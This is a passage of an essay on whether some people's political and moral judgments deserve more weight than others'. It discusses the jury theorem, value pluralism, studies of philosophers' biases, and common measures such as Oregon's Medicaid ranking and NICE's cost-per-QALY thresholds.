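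The difficulty of measuring competence also undermines Mulligan's advice to individual citizens. He describes Sally, who has studied the ethics of abortion as carefully as anyone could and reached a conclusion. The government offers to let her set the policy by decree. Mulligan says she should refuse, even if she expects the majority to choose the opposite policy, because the collective process is more likely to be right than she is. He compares her to a parent who doubts that vaccines are safe but vaccinates her child anyway, because she recognizes that the scientists' collective verdict is more reliable than hers.

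The parent's reasoning is sound. She and the scientists both want a healthy child, and researchers can check a vaccine by counting the people who fall ill. Sally has no comparable way to check who is right. Suppose she gives herself a 70 percent chance of being right. If 1,001 other citizens vote independently and are each right 55 percent of the time, their majority is right more than 99.9 percent of the time, and she should turn the offer down. If they are each right 45 percent of the time, their majority is wrong more than 99.9 percent of the time, and she should accept. Her duty depends on which figure is closer to the truth, and she has no way to find out.

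### Goods that nothing ranks

The economist Duncan Black, one of the founders of the modern theory of voting, saw no sense in talking about the probability that a voter's opinion is correct, because he could conceive of no test for it. In a 1958 book on committees and elections, he granted that one can at least imagine a test of whether a judge was right about a defendant's guilt.

Black's conclusion is too sweeping. Some referendums depend heavily on facts, such as whether a bridge will stand. A question can also have an answer that nobody can ever check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the evidence in a trial can be inconclusive even though the defendant either did it or didn't. Black's doubt is more persuasive about voting weights, because a group can't give its members log-odds weights based on a probability that nobody could estimate, even if the probability exists.

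Value pluralism gives a reason to think that some questions have no right answer even if morality is objective. It holds that there are several real goods that can't be reduced to one another, that they sometimes conflict, and that reason alone can't settle every conflict. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin made this view famous in the 1950s, but Mulligan credits Sterling Lamprecht, who set it out in 1920. Lamprecht imagined a military commander who can protect the cathedral at Chartres or save some of his soldiers' lives, but not both. A utilitarian would convert the cathedral and the soldiers' lives into amounts of happiness and compare the totals, but a pluralist denies that any such conversion is possible.

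Two options that can't be ranked aren't necessarily equally good. Suppose the commander can't rank saving the cathedral against saving 50 soldiers. If the options were equal in value, saving 51 soldiers would be better than saving the cathedral. If he still can't rank the two with 51 soldiers at stake, the goods may lack a common scale. The philosopher Joseph Raz treated this pattern as the mark of incommensurable values. A skeptic can reply that the commander may be unable to detect small differences in value, as someone may be unable to tell which of two similar suitcases is heavier.

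Pluralism still allows for some mistakes. If one deployment would lose more lives than another and also leave the cathedral more exposed, choosing it would be an error, and a staff officer could point that out. Experts can therefore rule out options that are worse than an alternative in every respect, even if nothing ranks the options that remain. People can disagree about those without anyone being wrong. The philosopher Robert Talisse, whom Mulligan quotes, calls this "no fault" disagreement, in which each side correctly sees the importance of a good that the other ranks lower. Giving the better judge extra votes would serve no purpose there, because neither side has judged badly.

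Mulligan believes that pluralism is true. He concedes that his framework therefore can't be applied to conflicts between plural values, and that a town's choice between a library and a ballet company may be one of them. This concession is larger than he suggests, because if justice itself includes several goods with no fixed ranking, a shared wish for justice may leave many disputes without a single right answer. His claim that politics is mostly a search for truth would then depend on how many disputes have a single right answer, as the commander's does, and he doesn't try to count them.

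Mulligan argues that pluralism threatens fair voting as well, because fairness is one more good alongside the others, and a pluralist has no obvious reason to put it above the cathedral or the soldiers. He then suggests a possible answer, that fairness may be a good of a different order. This is plausible in ordinary cases. Friends who can't eat at both restaurants can choose either one fairly, so fairness doesn't compete with either choice. It conflicts with other goods only when a fair vote would produce something terrible.

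### A standard without moral facts

Defenders of the jury theorem can reply to Black and the pluralists that they don't need moral realism, the view that moral facts hold whatever anyone thinks of them. They need only a standard that is fixed before the vote. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's examples, logical facts determine whether an argument is valid, and empirical facts determine whether a climate forecast is accurate. A parliament that votes on health spending also needs normative facts, but the society itself could have created them.

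According to the encyclopedia, the problem with political questions is also often that their meaning is unclear, not that they have no answer. People choosing a president, for example, might be asking who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. Once they settle on one question, some answers are better than others.

This is mathematically correct, but it helps least where people disagree most deeply. A town whose charter requires it to minimize traffic deaths can judge its road plans by that standard, but a country divided over abortion is divided because it has no shared convention about abortion.

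In *The metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy*, Schamberger (2021) examines three possible standards for judging whether a law is correct. Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann had offered all three in a 2018 book defending democracy with the jury theorem. Under realism, the correct law is the one the moral facts support. Under conventionalism, it is the one the community's prevailing values support. Under majoritarianism, it is the one that is correct from the majority's point of view.

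Schamberger objects to the realist version because democracies disagree too much. If the 600 members of a parliament vote independently and are each right 55 percent of the time, the majority is right more than 99 percent of the time. Two such parliaments should then disagree on the same question in no more than about 2 percent of cases. But real parliaments have reached opposite decisions about same-sex marriage, euthanasia and drugs, and many countries reverse their economic policies whenever the government changes.

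One reply is that the right law may vary with a country's circumstances. Schamberger accepts this in part, since a rich country in a slump may be right to borrow when a heavily indebted one is not. To show how little circumstances explain, he imagines the British Parliament and the US Congress trading places permanently, with each group well acquainted with its new country. He expects the British politicians to raise US spending on health care and cut spending on the military, and the Americans to do the opposite in Britain. This is a guess, though a reasonable one. If he is right, much of the difference between the two countries' laws comes from the legislators and not from the countries.

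But disagreement between parliaments doesn't prove that their members are incompetent. Members of one parliament share newspapers, schools and a political culture, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If these shared influences limited every parliament's accuracy to 80 percent, any two would disagree about a third of the time, though both were usually right. Schamberger allows that some condition other than competence may have failed. His argument is stronger against the claim that parliaments are nearly infallible than against the claim that they are fairly reliable.

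The other two standards are easier to apply, because a pollster can find out what most people think and a social scientist can study which values prevail. But Schamberger points out that many legislators aren't trying to meet either standard. They vote with their party, follow their conscience or pursue their own idea of the national interest. Both standards also leave little room for criticism. If most people in a country disapprove of same-sex marriage, a ban is the correct law there by the majoritarian standard. By the same standard, a campaigner who calls the ban unjust is mistaken until she persuades enough people.

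### Checking the experts

If a contest of values has a right answer and some people are better than others at finding it, a group that wants to give those people more votes has to know who they are. Williams (2025), in *Does this democracy work?*, compares the problem to measuring temperature before anyone had a trusted thermometer. A chemist needs an accurate thermometer to know how hot the water is, but she can't check the thermometer's accuracy without already knowing the water's temperature. Similarly, someone who wants to know whether an election chose correctly must know whether the voters were reliable, and the best evidence of their reliability would be that they chose correctly. Williams says that people who favor rule by experts face this problem as much as democrats do.

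Researchers have tried to avoid this circularity by testing voters on something measurable. William Berger and Adam Sales studied US presidential elections since 1980 and found that voters usually chose the candidate who was better for economic growth. According to their model, at least five of the elections would have gone the other way in the popular vote if voters had judged the economy at random. Williams objects that the candidate who is better for growth may not be better for justice. The study is therefore evidence of voters' competence only to people who already accept growth as the measure.

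The philosopher David Estlund proposed testing democracies on disasters that everyone wants to avoid, such as famine, genocide and economic collapse. If democracies avoid these, he argued, we have some reason to trust them on other matters. Williams replies that people disagree about which disasters belong on the list, and gives the Iraq War as an example. He adds that success with disasters may not carry over to other decisions, since people have unusually strong reasons to pay attention when a famine threatens. The test is also of limited use for identifying experts, because ranking people by moral competence requires questions that some of them get wrong, and almost everyone today would agree that genocide is bad.

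The pattern of votes is no better guide to voters' competence. Estlund and Goodin suggested estimating it from the size of the majority, but Williams points out that a 98 percent majority would suggest an average competence of either 0.98 or 0.02. The method for estimating competence from past votes has the same ambiguity. Researchers using that method could assume that a unanimous group is more likely right than wrong, but someone who thinks that most people in history were wrong about slavery has a reason to reject that assumption for moral questions.

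The philosopher Hasok Chang has described how chemists escaped the circularity in measuring temperature. They started with sensations of hot and cold, built instruments that roughly matched those sensations, and then used the instruments to correct both the sensations and earlier instruments. They found, for example, that the boiling point of water was less steady than they had thought, so they used the temperature of steam as their fixed point instead. Williams thinks evaluations of democracy could proceed in a similar way, with research on elections and research on their outcomes correcting each other. But he warns that the public may not trust the researchers. He also warns that a democracy, unlike a thermometer, may work less well when people lose faith in it, because voters who hear that it works badly may put less effort into voting well.

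Williams also warns against treating success on factual questions as evidence of success on moral ones. If all experts agree on the facts but differ in their values, at best a few of them have the right values. A hydrologist's accurate forecasts are therefore a reason to believe her next forecast, but they are not evidence for or against the margin of safety she chooses.

### When nobody has the authority to say

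In *The Epistemic Circumstances of Democracy*, the philosopher Fabienne Peter (2016) argues for democracy on the grounds that there is no recognized authority. She starts with a town deciding whether to build a bridge, where the only consideration is whether the bridge would be stable. The town engineer can find out, so voting on it would be pointless or even crazy. Peter concludes that people who defend democracy as a way of finding correct decisions face a dilemma. If someone has the authority to say which decisions are correct, the town should follow that person instead of voting. If it votes anyway, it must have some reason other than finding the truth.

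Peter thinks the case for democracy is stronger when nobody has expert authority on the question. Suppose two friends split a restaurant bill, and one calculates £26 each and the other £28. If they are usually equally good at arithmetic, both should become less confident. If one of them says £280, more than the whole bill, the other can ignore it. Peter believes that some political disputes resemble the first case, because people who have examined the same evidence disagree and neither side can show that the other has made a mistake. Each side then owes the other a hearing, and if they must still decide, they have a reason to do it together.

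Her main example is a factual dispute over whether a minimum wage would raise unemployment. Her boundary therefore differs from the one between facts and values. Economists may lack the authority to settle some factual questions, and if there were recognized moral experts, her argument would support following them. It is also unclear whether opponents on abortion are equals in her sense. The philosopher Adam Elga observes that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related moral questions too, so each has grounds for doubting the other's judgment on the whole subject. They would then have less reason to lower their confidence, but would still have no third party to settle the dispute.

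Horst Rittel, a design theorist who taught planners and architects at Berkeley, reached a similar view by studying practical planning problems. In the early 1970s he wrote that these problems involve a "symmetry of ignorance." Every step in planning a highway, for instance, depends on judgments about what ought to be, such as whose neighborhood should bear the noise. Rittel thought that a degree or title gives nobody better knowledge of these matters, and that the knowledge a plan requires is spread among the people it will affect. He concluded that experts could help guide the process but had no special standing on its outcome.

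Rittel's phrase "symmetry of ignorance" is misleading. Ignorance of the facts is far from symmetrical, since a traffic engineer can predict the noise much better than the residents can. On matters of value, "ignorance" implies that there is something to know, but if the pluralists are right, the residents and the engineer may all fully understand the goods at stake and still disagree. Rittel's claim is most defensible as a claim about credentials. An engineering degree is evidence that its holder can calculate loads and traffic flows, but not that she weighs noise against travel time correctly.

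### Are moral philosophers moral experts?

In 1972, the philosopher Peter Singer argued that moral experts are possible and that moral philosophers have a good claim to be among them. He was responding to an older view, associated with C. D. Broad, that philosophers have no special information about right and wrong. Singer replied that information isn't all that matters. Someone who understands moral concepts, can tell a valid argument from an invalid one, and has time to gather the facts and think about them should reach a sound conclusion more often than someone without these advantages.

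Singer's argument is plausible for errors that people of any moral outlook would recognize, since a trained philosopher should be quicker to notice that two of her opinions contradict each other or that a conclusion doesn't follow. But valid reasoning from a false premise can still lead to a false conclusion, and the deepest disagreements are about premises. Julia Driver, who has also defended moral expertise, distinguishes expertise in judging, in acting well and in analyzing moral questions. Singer's advantages bear most directly on analysis. Sarah McGrath argued in 2011 that moral judgment lacks the kind of independent check that lets laypeople identify good weather forecasters, which is the thermometer problem applied to individuals.

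Even if nobody can test philosophers' moral judgments against the truth, researchers can test whether irrelevant things influence them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of moral scenarios to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities, and varied the order within each pair. In one well-known pair of this kind, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander intervenes. In one scenario, he can switch it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, he can stop it only by pushing someone in front of it. Many people judge switching more harshly if they have just read about pushing.

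The order of the cases can't affect what is right, so a moral expert should be less sensitive to it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found effects of similar size in all three groups. The order also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterward. One was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is harder to justify than causing the same harm as a side effect. This result is more troubling than the first because philosophers are supposed to use principles to correct their reactions to cases, and here the reactions seem to have shaped the principles.

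The philosophers might have done better with a warning or more time. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015) reports a second study, in which Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared philosophers with other academics and made some participants wait and consider different ways of describing the case. They recruited hundreds of academics with graduate degrees in philosophy, according to Schwitzgebel's preview of the study, *Professional Philosophers' Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects* (2014). Each participant saw two trolley problems and two cases modeled on an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman.

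In that experiment, a disease threatens to kill 600 people. One program would save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When Tversky and Kahneman described the programs by the number of people saved, 72 percent of participants chose the certain one. When they described the same programs by the number who would die, only 22 percent did. The philosophers in the 2015 study were as susceptible to framing and order as the other academics, and neither the delay nor expertise on the issues in question made them less so.

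These experiments are valuable because they don't assume any answer to the moral questions. Someone who prefers the certain program when 200 people "will be saved" and rejects it when 400 "will die" is not consistently applying any values. So the results count against the claim that philosophical training makes moral judgment more stable. They are weaker evidence about how often philosophers are right. If the share of a group giving a certain answer changes by 20 percentage points with the order of the cases, at least a fifth of the group must be wrong in one order or the other, but average accuracy could still be as high as 90 percent. The studies also measured quick reactions to artificial cases, whereas a philosopher who advises a government on organ donation may have spent years on the subject and heard many objections.

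Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes an "expertise defense," the argument that findings about laypeople's unreliable intuitions don't apply to trained philosophers. According to Tobia et al., this defense must show that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and are less likely to be influenced by irrelevant factors. The best evidence for this defense is modest. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested expert ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. The ethicists also showed some of the biases, but in some cases they had a slight advantage.

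Another test of expertise is whether the supposed experts agree. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers collected answers from 1,785 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries. About 37 percent accepted or leaned toward virtue ethics, which focuses on good character, 32 percent favored deontology, which focuses on duties, and 31 percent favored consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Some chose more than one. If exactly one of these theories is correct, at most about 37 percent of respondents favored it, which is only slightly better than the one-in-three chance of picking it at random.

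This result weakens the case for letting a philosopher's favorite theory determine policy. It doesn't rule out expertise on particular questions, because rival theories often lead to the same recommendation, just as physicists can disagree about how to interpret quantum mechanics while making the same predictions. In the survey, about 82 percent of philosophers considered first-trimester abortion permissible when there were no special circumstances, and 13 percent did not.

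Such agreement could reflect knowledge, but it could also arise because people with certain political and religious views are more likely to become philosophers, or because colleagues influence one another. A survey can't separate these explanations, and an opponent of abortion has no reason to attribute the agreement to knowledge merely because the profession leans heavily to one side. About 62 percent of the philosophers accepted or leaned toward moral realism and 26 percent toward anti-realism, so the profession is also divided over whether there are moral facts for experts to know.

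### Knowing better and having the right to rule

In *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, Estlund argues that passing every reasonable test of moral expertise would not by itself entitle someone to rule. He accepts that some political decisions are objectively better than others. He uses this to criticize people who care only about fair procedures, since a coin toss between two policies would be fair but hardly anyone would want to govern that way. But he thinks a government may impose laws only on grounds that no reasonable citizen could object to. He counts a citizen's refusal to hand over her moral judgment to someone else as a reasonable objection, but not a man's rejection of the law because he wants to be king.

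Estlund concludes that there might be political truth, and people who know it, "without any moral basis for epistocracy," or rule by those who know. His argument fits the difference between doctors and moral advisers. A junior doctor can't reasonably object to following a specialist if hospital records show that more of the specialist's patients survive. A citizen has no comparable record for an ethicist, so she can reasonably doubt that the ethicist knows better. The argument would be weaker if such records existed, because refusing to follow someone demonstrably wiser would then mean accepting worse laws that make other people suffer.

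Peter (2008), in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, gives a reason for sharing decisions that would apply even if a ruler knew exactly what would make everyone better off. She borrows a distinction from Amartya Sen's work between people's well-being and their agency, meaning their capacity to form and pursue goals of their own. Such a ruler could look after people's well-being while ignoring their agency. Peter holds that respect for people with different values requires giving them a part in judging which society would be best, and that good results can't make up for leaving them out. Someone who cares only about results will reject this, so Peter's view is itself a position in a contest of values.

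Neither philosopher's argument prevents an expert from persuading people. A patient usually has to trust a specialist's diagnosis because checking it would require years of training, but people can often check a moral argument themselves if they are willing to follow it. Singer's best-known argument compares letting a child drown in a shallow pond to spare one's clothes with not giving money to charity when it could save a distant child. Readers who find this convincing can change their behavior and their votes without deferring to Singer, and those who think that distance or the number of other possible donors matters can say where they think he goes wrong.

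## Can a common measure be built where none is given?

Mulligan concedes that a city's choice between renovating its public libraries and starting a ballet company may have no right answer, but he imagines a way to give it one. In his example, the city has $10 million to spend on culture, and residents disagree about which project to fund. An alderman points out that both tastes are equally legitimate, so arguing about them will never settle the matter. He proposes choosing whichever project will make the city a happier place.

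If the residents agree, they have to predict which project would add more happiness instead of deciding whether books are better than dance. Some people may be better than others at making that prediction, and experts could study the question.

Mulligan's second example is a new country that must decide which side of the road to drive on. The choice looks arbitrary until someone produces evidence that driving on the left causes fewer accidents. Anyone who still prefers the right can point out that tourists are used to it, but then has to argue that convenience matters more than safety. People can easily agree on safety as the measure because hardly anyone cares about the side of the road for its own sake. People who love libraries value them for their own sake, so the alderman is asking them for a larger concession.

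He also has to say what "happier" means. Suppose that, according to a survey, the library would raise the life satisfaction of 20,000 residents by 0.1 points on a ten-point scale, and the ballet would raise that of 3,000 residents by 0.8 points. The ballet adds 2,400 points in total and the library 2,000, but the library makes far more people happier. If the library's users are the least satisfied people in the city, a resident who cares most about them has another reason to choose it. Better surveys could make all these figures more accurate, but the city would still have to decide which of them to use. And a resident who thinks a city owes its children books, whatever the effect on happiness, has no reason to accept the proposal. If the others outvote her, the city will have an official measure that not all its residents share.

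### Scores and weights

A group can also keep several goals, score every option on each of them, and decide how much each goal counts. Suppose a state is choosing between two responses to an epidemic. Option A is strict and scores 8 out of 10 on health and 3 on liberty. Option B is milder and scores 5 on health and 7 on liberty. If health gets a share w of the total weight and liberty gets the rest, the totals are:

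A: 8w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 5w

B: 5w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 2w

Policy A scores higher only if health gets more than 4/7 of the weight, or about 57 percent. Two epidemiologists who agree on all four scores can therefore recommend different policies. One who gives health half the weight prefers B by 6.0 to 5.5, and one who gives it 60 percent prefers A by 6.0 to 5.8.

New findings can change some people's minds. If a study shows that the strict policy would save more lives than expected, its health score might rise to 10. A would then win whenever health has more than 4/9 (about 44 percent) of the weight. The first epidemiologist should now switch to A, but someone who gives health only 40 percent should still prefer B.

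Weights are hard to choose because they depend on the scales. An analyst might rescale the original scores so that, on each goal, the worse option gets 0 and the better one gets 10. A then scores 10 on health and 0 on liberty, B scores the reverse, and A wins if health has more than half the weight. A voter who gives health 55 percent of the weight would get B with the original scores and A with the new ones, although neither her opinion nor the facts have changed. It is therefore better to ask her how much extra liberty would make up for a particular loss of health than to ask how much health matters compared with liberty, which is too vague.

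Adding up the scores is a value judgment too, because it lets a gain on one goal make up for any loss on the other. A compromise that scores 6 on health and 4.5 on liberty doesn't win under any choice of weights, but it is the only acceptable option for someone who insists on at least 6 for health and at least 4 for liberty.

A group can eliminate some options without agreeing on weights. A policy that scores 4 on health and 6 on liberty loses to B whatever the weights are. Burgman, Regan and colleagues (2014), in *Voting Systems for Environmental Decisions*, call removing such options the simplest defensible step a decision-maker can take. They cite a Finnish study that used this method to compare five plans for managing the water level of a lake and river, with ten stakeholder groups and ten criteria.

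### Prices instead of weights

Cost-benefit analysis uses money as the common scale. An analyst estimates how much the people who gain from a policy would pay for it and how much the people who lose would need as compensation, then recommends the policy with the largest surplus. The weights come from what people say they would pay or what they pay in similar situations, so no committee has to choose them.

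If 10,000 people would each pay $500 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $5 million to prevent one expected death. If the strict epidemic policy would save 200 more lives than the mild one, the analyst can use that figure to value the health benefit at $1 billion. If each of the state's 4 million residents would pay $300 to avoid the extra restrictions, avoiding them is worth $1.2 billion, so the mild policy is better by this measure.

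But what people would pay depends on how much money they have. If half the residents are poor and would pay only $100 to avoid the restrictions, avoiding them is worth $800 million in total and the strict policy comes out ahead, even if the poorer half dislike the restrictions just as much as everyone else. Counting every dollar equally is therefore a choice about how much weight to give each person's preferences. An analyst can count a poor person's dollar for more, but somebody then has to decide how much more.

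A pluralist has a deeper objection. Suppose a survey finds that the public would pay $900 million to protect the cathedral at Chartres and $5 million to save one of the commander's soldiers. By this measure, the cathedral is worth 180 soldiers. The pluralist can accept that people would pay these amounts and still deny that the amounts show how many deaths protecting the cathedral would justify. Some people will also refuse to name a price, and an analyst who leaves them out measures only the opinions of those who accept the method.

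Defenders of cost-benefit analysis often reply that governments make such trades anyway. A city that refuses to spend $2 million on a road barrier that would save one life has in effect valued that life at less than $2 million. The refusal doesn't show that the city values lives at a consistent rate, or that a correct rate exists. The same city might spend $20 million on a fire station that would also save only one life.

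That inconsistency is the best argument for measuring. If similar barriers are available, the $20 million would save ten lives on the roads, and a pluralist can agree that this is better because both options save lives and this one saves more. A common measure is most convincing when the options offer different amounts of the same good. Health care looks like such a case, since most treatments aim at longer or healthier lives.

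### Oregon's list

In 1987, Oregon stopped paying for organ transplants under Medicaid, the public insurance program for Americans with low incomes. *The Oregon Health Plan* (Bodenheimer, 1997) describes how Coby Howard, a seven-year-old boy, then developed leukemia, needed a bone marrow transplant, and died amid much publicity. John Kitzhaber, an emergency physician who was president of the state senate, wanted Medicaid to cover everyone below the federal poverty line and to afford this by no longer paying for the least valuable treatments.

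The legislature passed his plan in 1989 and created a commission of five physicians, a public health nurse, a social worker and four representatives of consumers and purchasers. The commission was to rank all treatments by importance. The legislature would then draw a line on the list, and Medicaid would pay for everything above it.

The commission computed its first list in five steps:

1. It paired each condition with a treatment, such as appendicitis with an appendectomy.
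2. It asked medical specialists how patients fared with the treatment and without it.
3. It surveyed 1,001 residents by telephone, asking them to rate symptoms and limitations from 0, "as bad as death," to 100, good health.
4. It used the ratings to calculate how much each treatment improved a patient's health, and multiplied this by how long the improvement lasted.
5. It divided the cost of the treatment by the result and ranked the treatments from cheapest to most expensive per unit of benefit.

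*Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, an appendix to a report for Congress, explains the scale that the commission adapted. Perfect health scores 1, and each health problem lowers the score. With weights from an earlier survey in California, a person who has a bad cough, spends the day in bed and can do little except look after herself scores 1 − 0.257 − 0.077 − 0.061, or 0.605. A $395 treatment that restored her to full health for a year would therefore add 0.395 "well-years," at a cost of $1,000 per well-year.

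According to Perry and Hotze (2011), in *Oregon’s Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services*, the first public list, of about 2,000 procedures, came out in May 1990. Under that ranking, Medicaid might have paid for tooth caps but not emergency surgery for appendicitis. DiPrete and Coffman, in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, add that the list ranked treatments for crooked teeth caused by thumb-sucking above moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions. All the commissioners, both doctors and laypeople, found that the list conflicted with their judgment. CancerNetwork quotes their chair, an accountant, calling it "disastrous."

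Invented figures show how such a ranking can arise. A $40 tooth cap that improves a patient's health by 0.1 for four years adds 0.4 well-years, at $100 per well-year. A $5,000 appendectomy that gives a dying patient 40 years of good health adds 40 well-years, at $125 per well-year, so it ranks below the tooth cap.

The residents' ratings were supposed to capture how important it is to treat a condition, so DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the plan, aren't quite right to conclude that this kind of analysis can't address it. In the invented example, the appendectomy is worth a hundred times as much as a single cap under the formula. But $5,000 would buy 125 caps, which together add 50 well-years, so these small benefits outweigh a life. Many people refuse that trade. *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* recounts that the ethicist Albert Jonsen described this refusal in 1986 as the "rule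 of rescue," a felt duty to save identifiable people from imminent death even when the money would do more good elsewhere.

Bad data may also explain some of the strange rankings. *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) compared Oregon's lists with published estimates of cost-effectiveness. The correlation between the rankings was −0.08 for the 1990 list, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. It was 0.39 for the 1991 list, which the commission made after abandoning the formula. The first list was barely a ranking by cost-effectiveness, so its failure is weak evidence against the method. But better data would not have satisfied people who think no number of tooth caps is worth a life.

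The commission replaced the formula with 17 ranked categories. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first, followed by maternity care and then by treatments that prevent death without full recovery. Infertility services ranked fifteenth, and treatments that hardly improve quality of life came last. Within each category, the commission ranked treatments by effectiveness and cost. It then moved individual items "by hand" when a position seemed wrong. The 1991 list had 709 pairs of conditions and treatments, and the state proposed to pay for the first 587.

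Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in *OTA Releases Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Proposal* (1992) that the ranking ultimately depended on the commissioners' judgment, because the evidence on health outcomes was "entirely inadequate" for a scientific one. The office still thought the result was not irrational and seemed acceptable to Oregonians. It is less clear whose values the ranking reflected. Bodenheimer reports that two-thirds of the people who came to the public forums the commission sponsored were health care providers and only 5 percent were on Medicaid.

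Oregon needed federal permission to use the list, and in 1992 the federal government refused. Its lawyers argued that the telephone survey might reflect prejudice against people with disabilities. If people who have never used a wheelchair rate life in one as very bad, a treatment that saves a patient's life but leaves her in a wheelchair will seem to achieve less. The state had to remove the survey results, which gave the commissioners' judgment even more influence. Bodenheimer notes that 85 percent of items kept almost the same rank under the revised method. The Clinton administration approved the plan in 1993, and it started in February 1994.

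In 2006 the commission returned to a formula, with weights it chose itself. It gave maternity and newborn care a weight of 100, prevention 95, treatment of nonfatal conditions 20 and "inconsequential care" 1. It added up scores for matters such as suffering and years of healthy life, then multiplied the total by the category's weight, the treatment's effectiveness and how often patients need medical care for the condition. Other things being equal, a maternity service with a total of 6 points would tie with a treatment for a nonfatal condition that had the maximum of 30. Many rankings changed, but DiPrete and Coffman expected that with a similar budget, almost the same treatments would fall below the funding line, in which case disputes about the weights matter less.

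The Oregon Health Authority's *Notice of Intent* (2026) explains how the state will comply with a federal order to stop using the ranking to decide coverage by January 1, 2027. The list had 641 lines in 2026, and Medicaid paid for 470 of them. Oregon will keep the list as a guide to which treatments are medically necessary.

### NICE and the price of a healthy year

England has a similar measure but has never relied on it for a complete ranking. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has advised the National Health Service (NHS) since 1999 on which treatments are worth their cost. Its main unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in a state of health rated 0.6 counts as 0.6.

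NICE compares a new treatment with the existing one. If a drug raises a patient's quality of life from 0.6 to 0.7 for four years, it adds 0.4 QALYs. If it also costs £12,000 more than the existing treatment, the cost is £30,000 per QALY. The NHS has a limited budget, so the money must come from other patients' care. If that care would have produced one QALY for every £20,000, other patients lose 0.6 QALYs so that this patient can gain 0.4.

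Rawlins and Culyer, NICE's chair and former vice chair, distinguished two kinds of judgment in *National Institute for Clinical Excellence and its value judgments* (British Medical Journal, 2004). Scientific judgments are about how good the evidence is, and social judgments are about what is good for society. Rawlins and Culyer trusted NICE's experts to make scientific judgments but wrote that NICE and its advisers had "no particular legitimacy" to determine the public's values. NICE had therefore created a Citizens Council, a representative sample of the public that met to discuss social judgments. The council advised, for example, that a patient's age should matter if it affects the risks or benefits of a treatment, but that NICE should not favor people merely because of their age or social role.

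The same principle lies behind NICE's usual assumption that a QALY is worth the same whoever receives it. But its committees could make exceptions. They rejected anakinra, an arthritis drug, at £69,000 per QALY, but accepted imatinib, a leukemia drug, at £49,000 per QALY for patients in the final phase of the disease who had not taken it before. NICE had already approved imatinib for earlier phases, and the committee thought it unfair to refuse people who had missed the chance to take it sooner.

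Scientific and social judgments are hard to keep apart in practice. Rawlins and Culyer report that two groups of drugs for multiple sclerosis cost £580,000 per QALY if analysts counted costs and benefits over five years, but £70,000 over twenty. Analysts need scientific evidence about how long the benefits last, but deciding whether to count a patient's return to work is a social judgment. *NICE and Fair?* (Charlton, 2019) shows how NICE came to settle that question in its technical manuals. In 1999 NICE let analysts include effects on economic productivity, but it excluded them in later editions. It also increasingly required a particular questionnaire for measuring quality of life, which some critics think undervalues mental health. An economist who follows the manual therefore applies the value judgments in it, even though she may make none of her own.

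Charlton also found that the Citizens Council had not met since 2015 and that detailed rules had largely replaced the principles it helped to write. One of these rules followed public protests in 2008, when NICE rejected several drugs for advanced cancer. From 2009, NICE allowed up to about £50,000 per QALY for treatments that extended the lives of terminally ill patients. As in Oregon, people were unwilling to rely on the standard calculation when patients were close to death.

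For more than twenty years, NICE normally accepted treatments that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. Rawlins and Culyer admitted that no evidence established where such limits should be set. NICE formally adopted the range in 2004, and the UK government describes it as a "pragmatic compromise between affordability and access" that reflected past decisions by NICE's committees.

The government then raised the range to £25,000–£35,000. NICE (2025) linked the change to an economic deal between Britain and the United States and to the government's industrial strategy. In the Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026), ministers also gave themselves the power to set the threshold in future, calling it "a matter of public policy." NICE still controls its other methods. Many respondents to the government's consultation feared political interference, and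 76 percent opposed releasing NICE from its duty to consult on changes that ministers order.

NICE (2026) announced in early April that the new range had taken effect. It applies to standard appraisals of medicines and other health technologies, while treatments for ultra-rare diseases keep a higher range of £100,000 to £300,000. NICE already recommends 91 percent of the treatments it evaluates and expects the change to add three to five medicines a year.

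The ministers' argument is persuasive about how much to spend on health, which no health economist can determine from data alone. But the threshold also affects how well the NHS spends the money it has. If £20,000 spent elsewhere in the NHS would still produce a QALY, every QALY it buys at £35,000 displaces 1.75 others unless ministers increase the budget. Some respondents warned of this kind of loss. Ministers might accept it for the sake of trade or investment, but NICE's calculations do not include those benefits. An elected government may be entitled to choose the threshold, but it may still need an economist to tell it what would be lost as a result.

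### Work for experts, and a new argument

Once a committee accepts a measure, it can find out who is good at applying it. If NICE's aim is to get as many QALYs as it can from a fixed budget, researchers can compare economists' estimates with what later happens to patients. The committee then has a reason to give the more accurate economists' estimates more weight, as long as it keeps that aim.

Agreeing on a measure first also lets people discuss what a year of life is worth before they know which patient will lose, and they don't have to repeat the whole argument for every drug. But they can't foresee every result the measure will produce. Oregon's commissioners learned something about their own values when they saw where tooth caps ranked, and it would have been foolish to follow the formula merely because they had agreed to it.

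If a group corrects every result it dislikes, the measure no longer constrains its decisions. Giving reasons can help distinguish principled exceptions from convenient ones. The committee that approved imatinib gave a reason that other patients in the same position could also use, whereas moving a treatment up a list "by hand" may leave the next patient with no reason to cite.

The alderman's city could face the same problem. If a survey shows that the ballet would add more happiness, some of the library's supporters may reply that happiness was never what mattered. They may have discovered what they really value, or they may just dislike losing, and the people who ran the survey can't tell which any better than anyone else can.

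## Can voters choose the ends and leave the means to experts?

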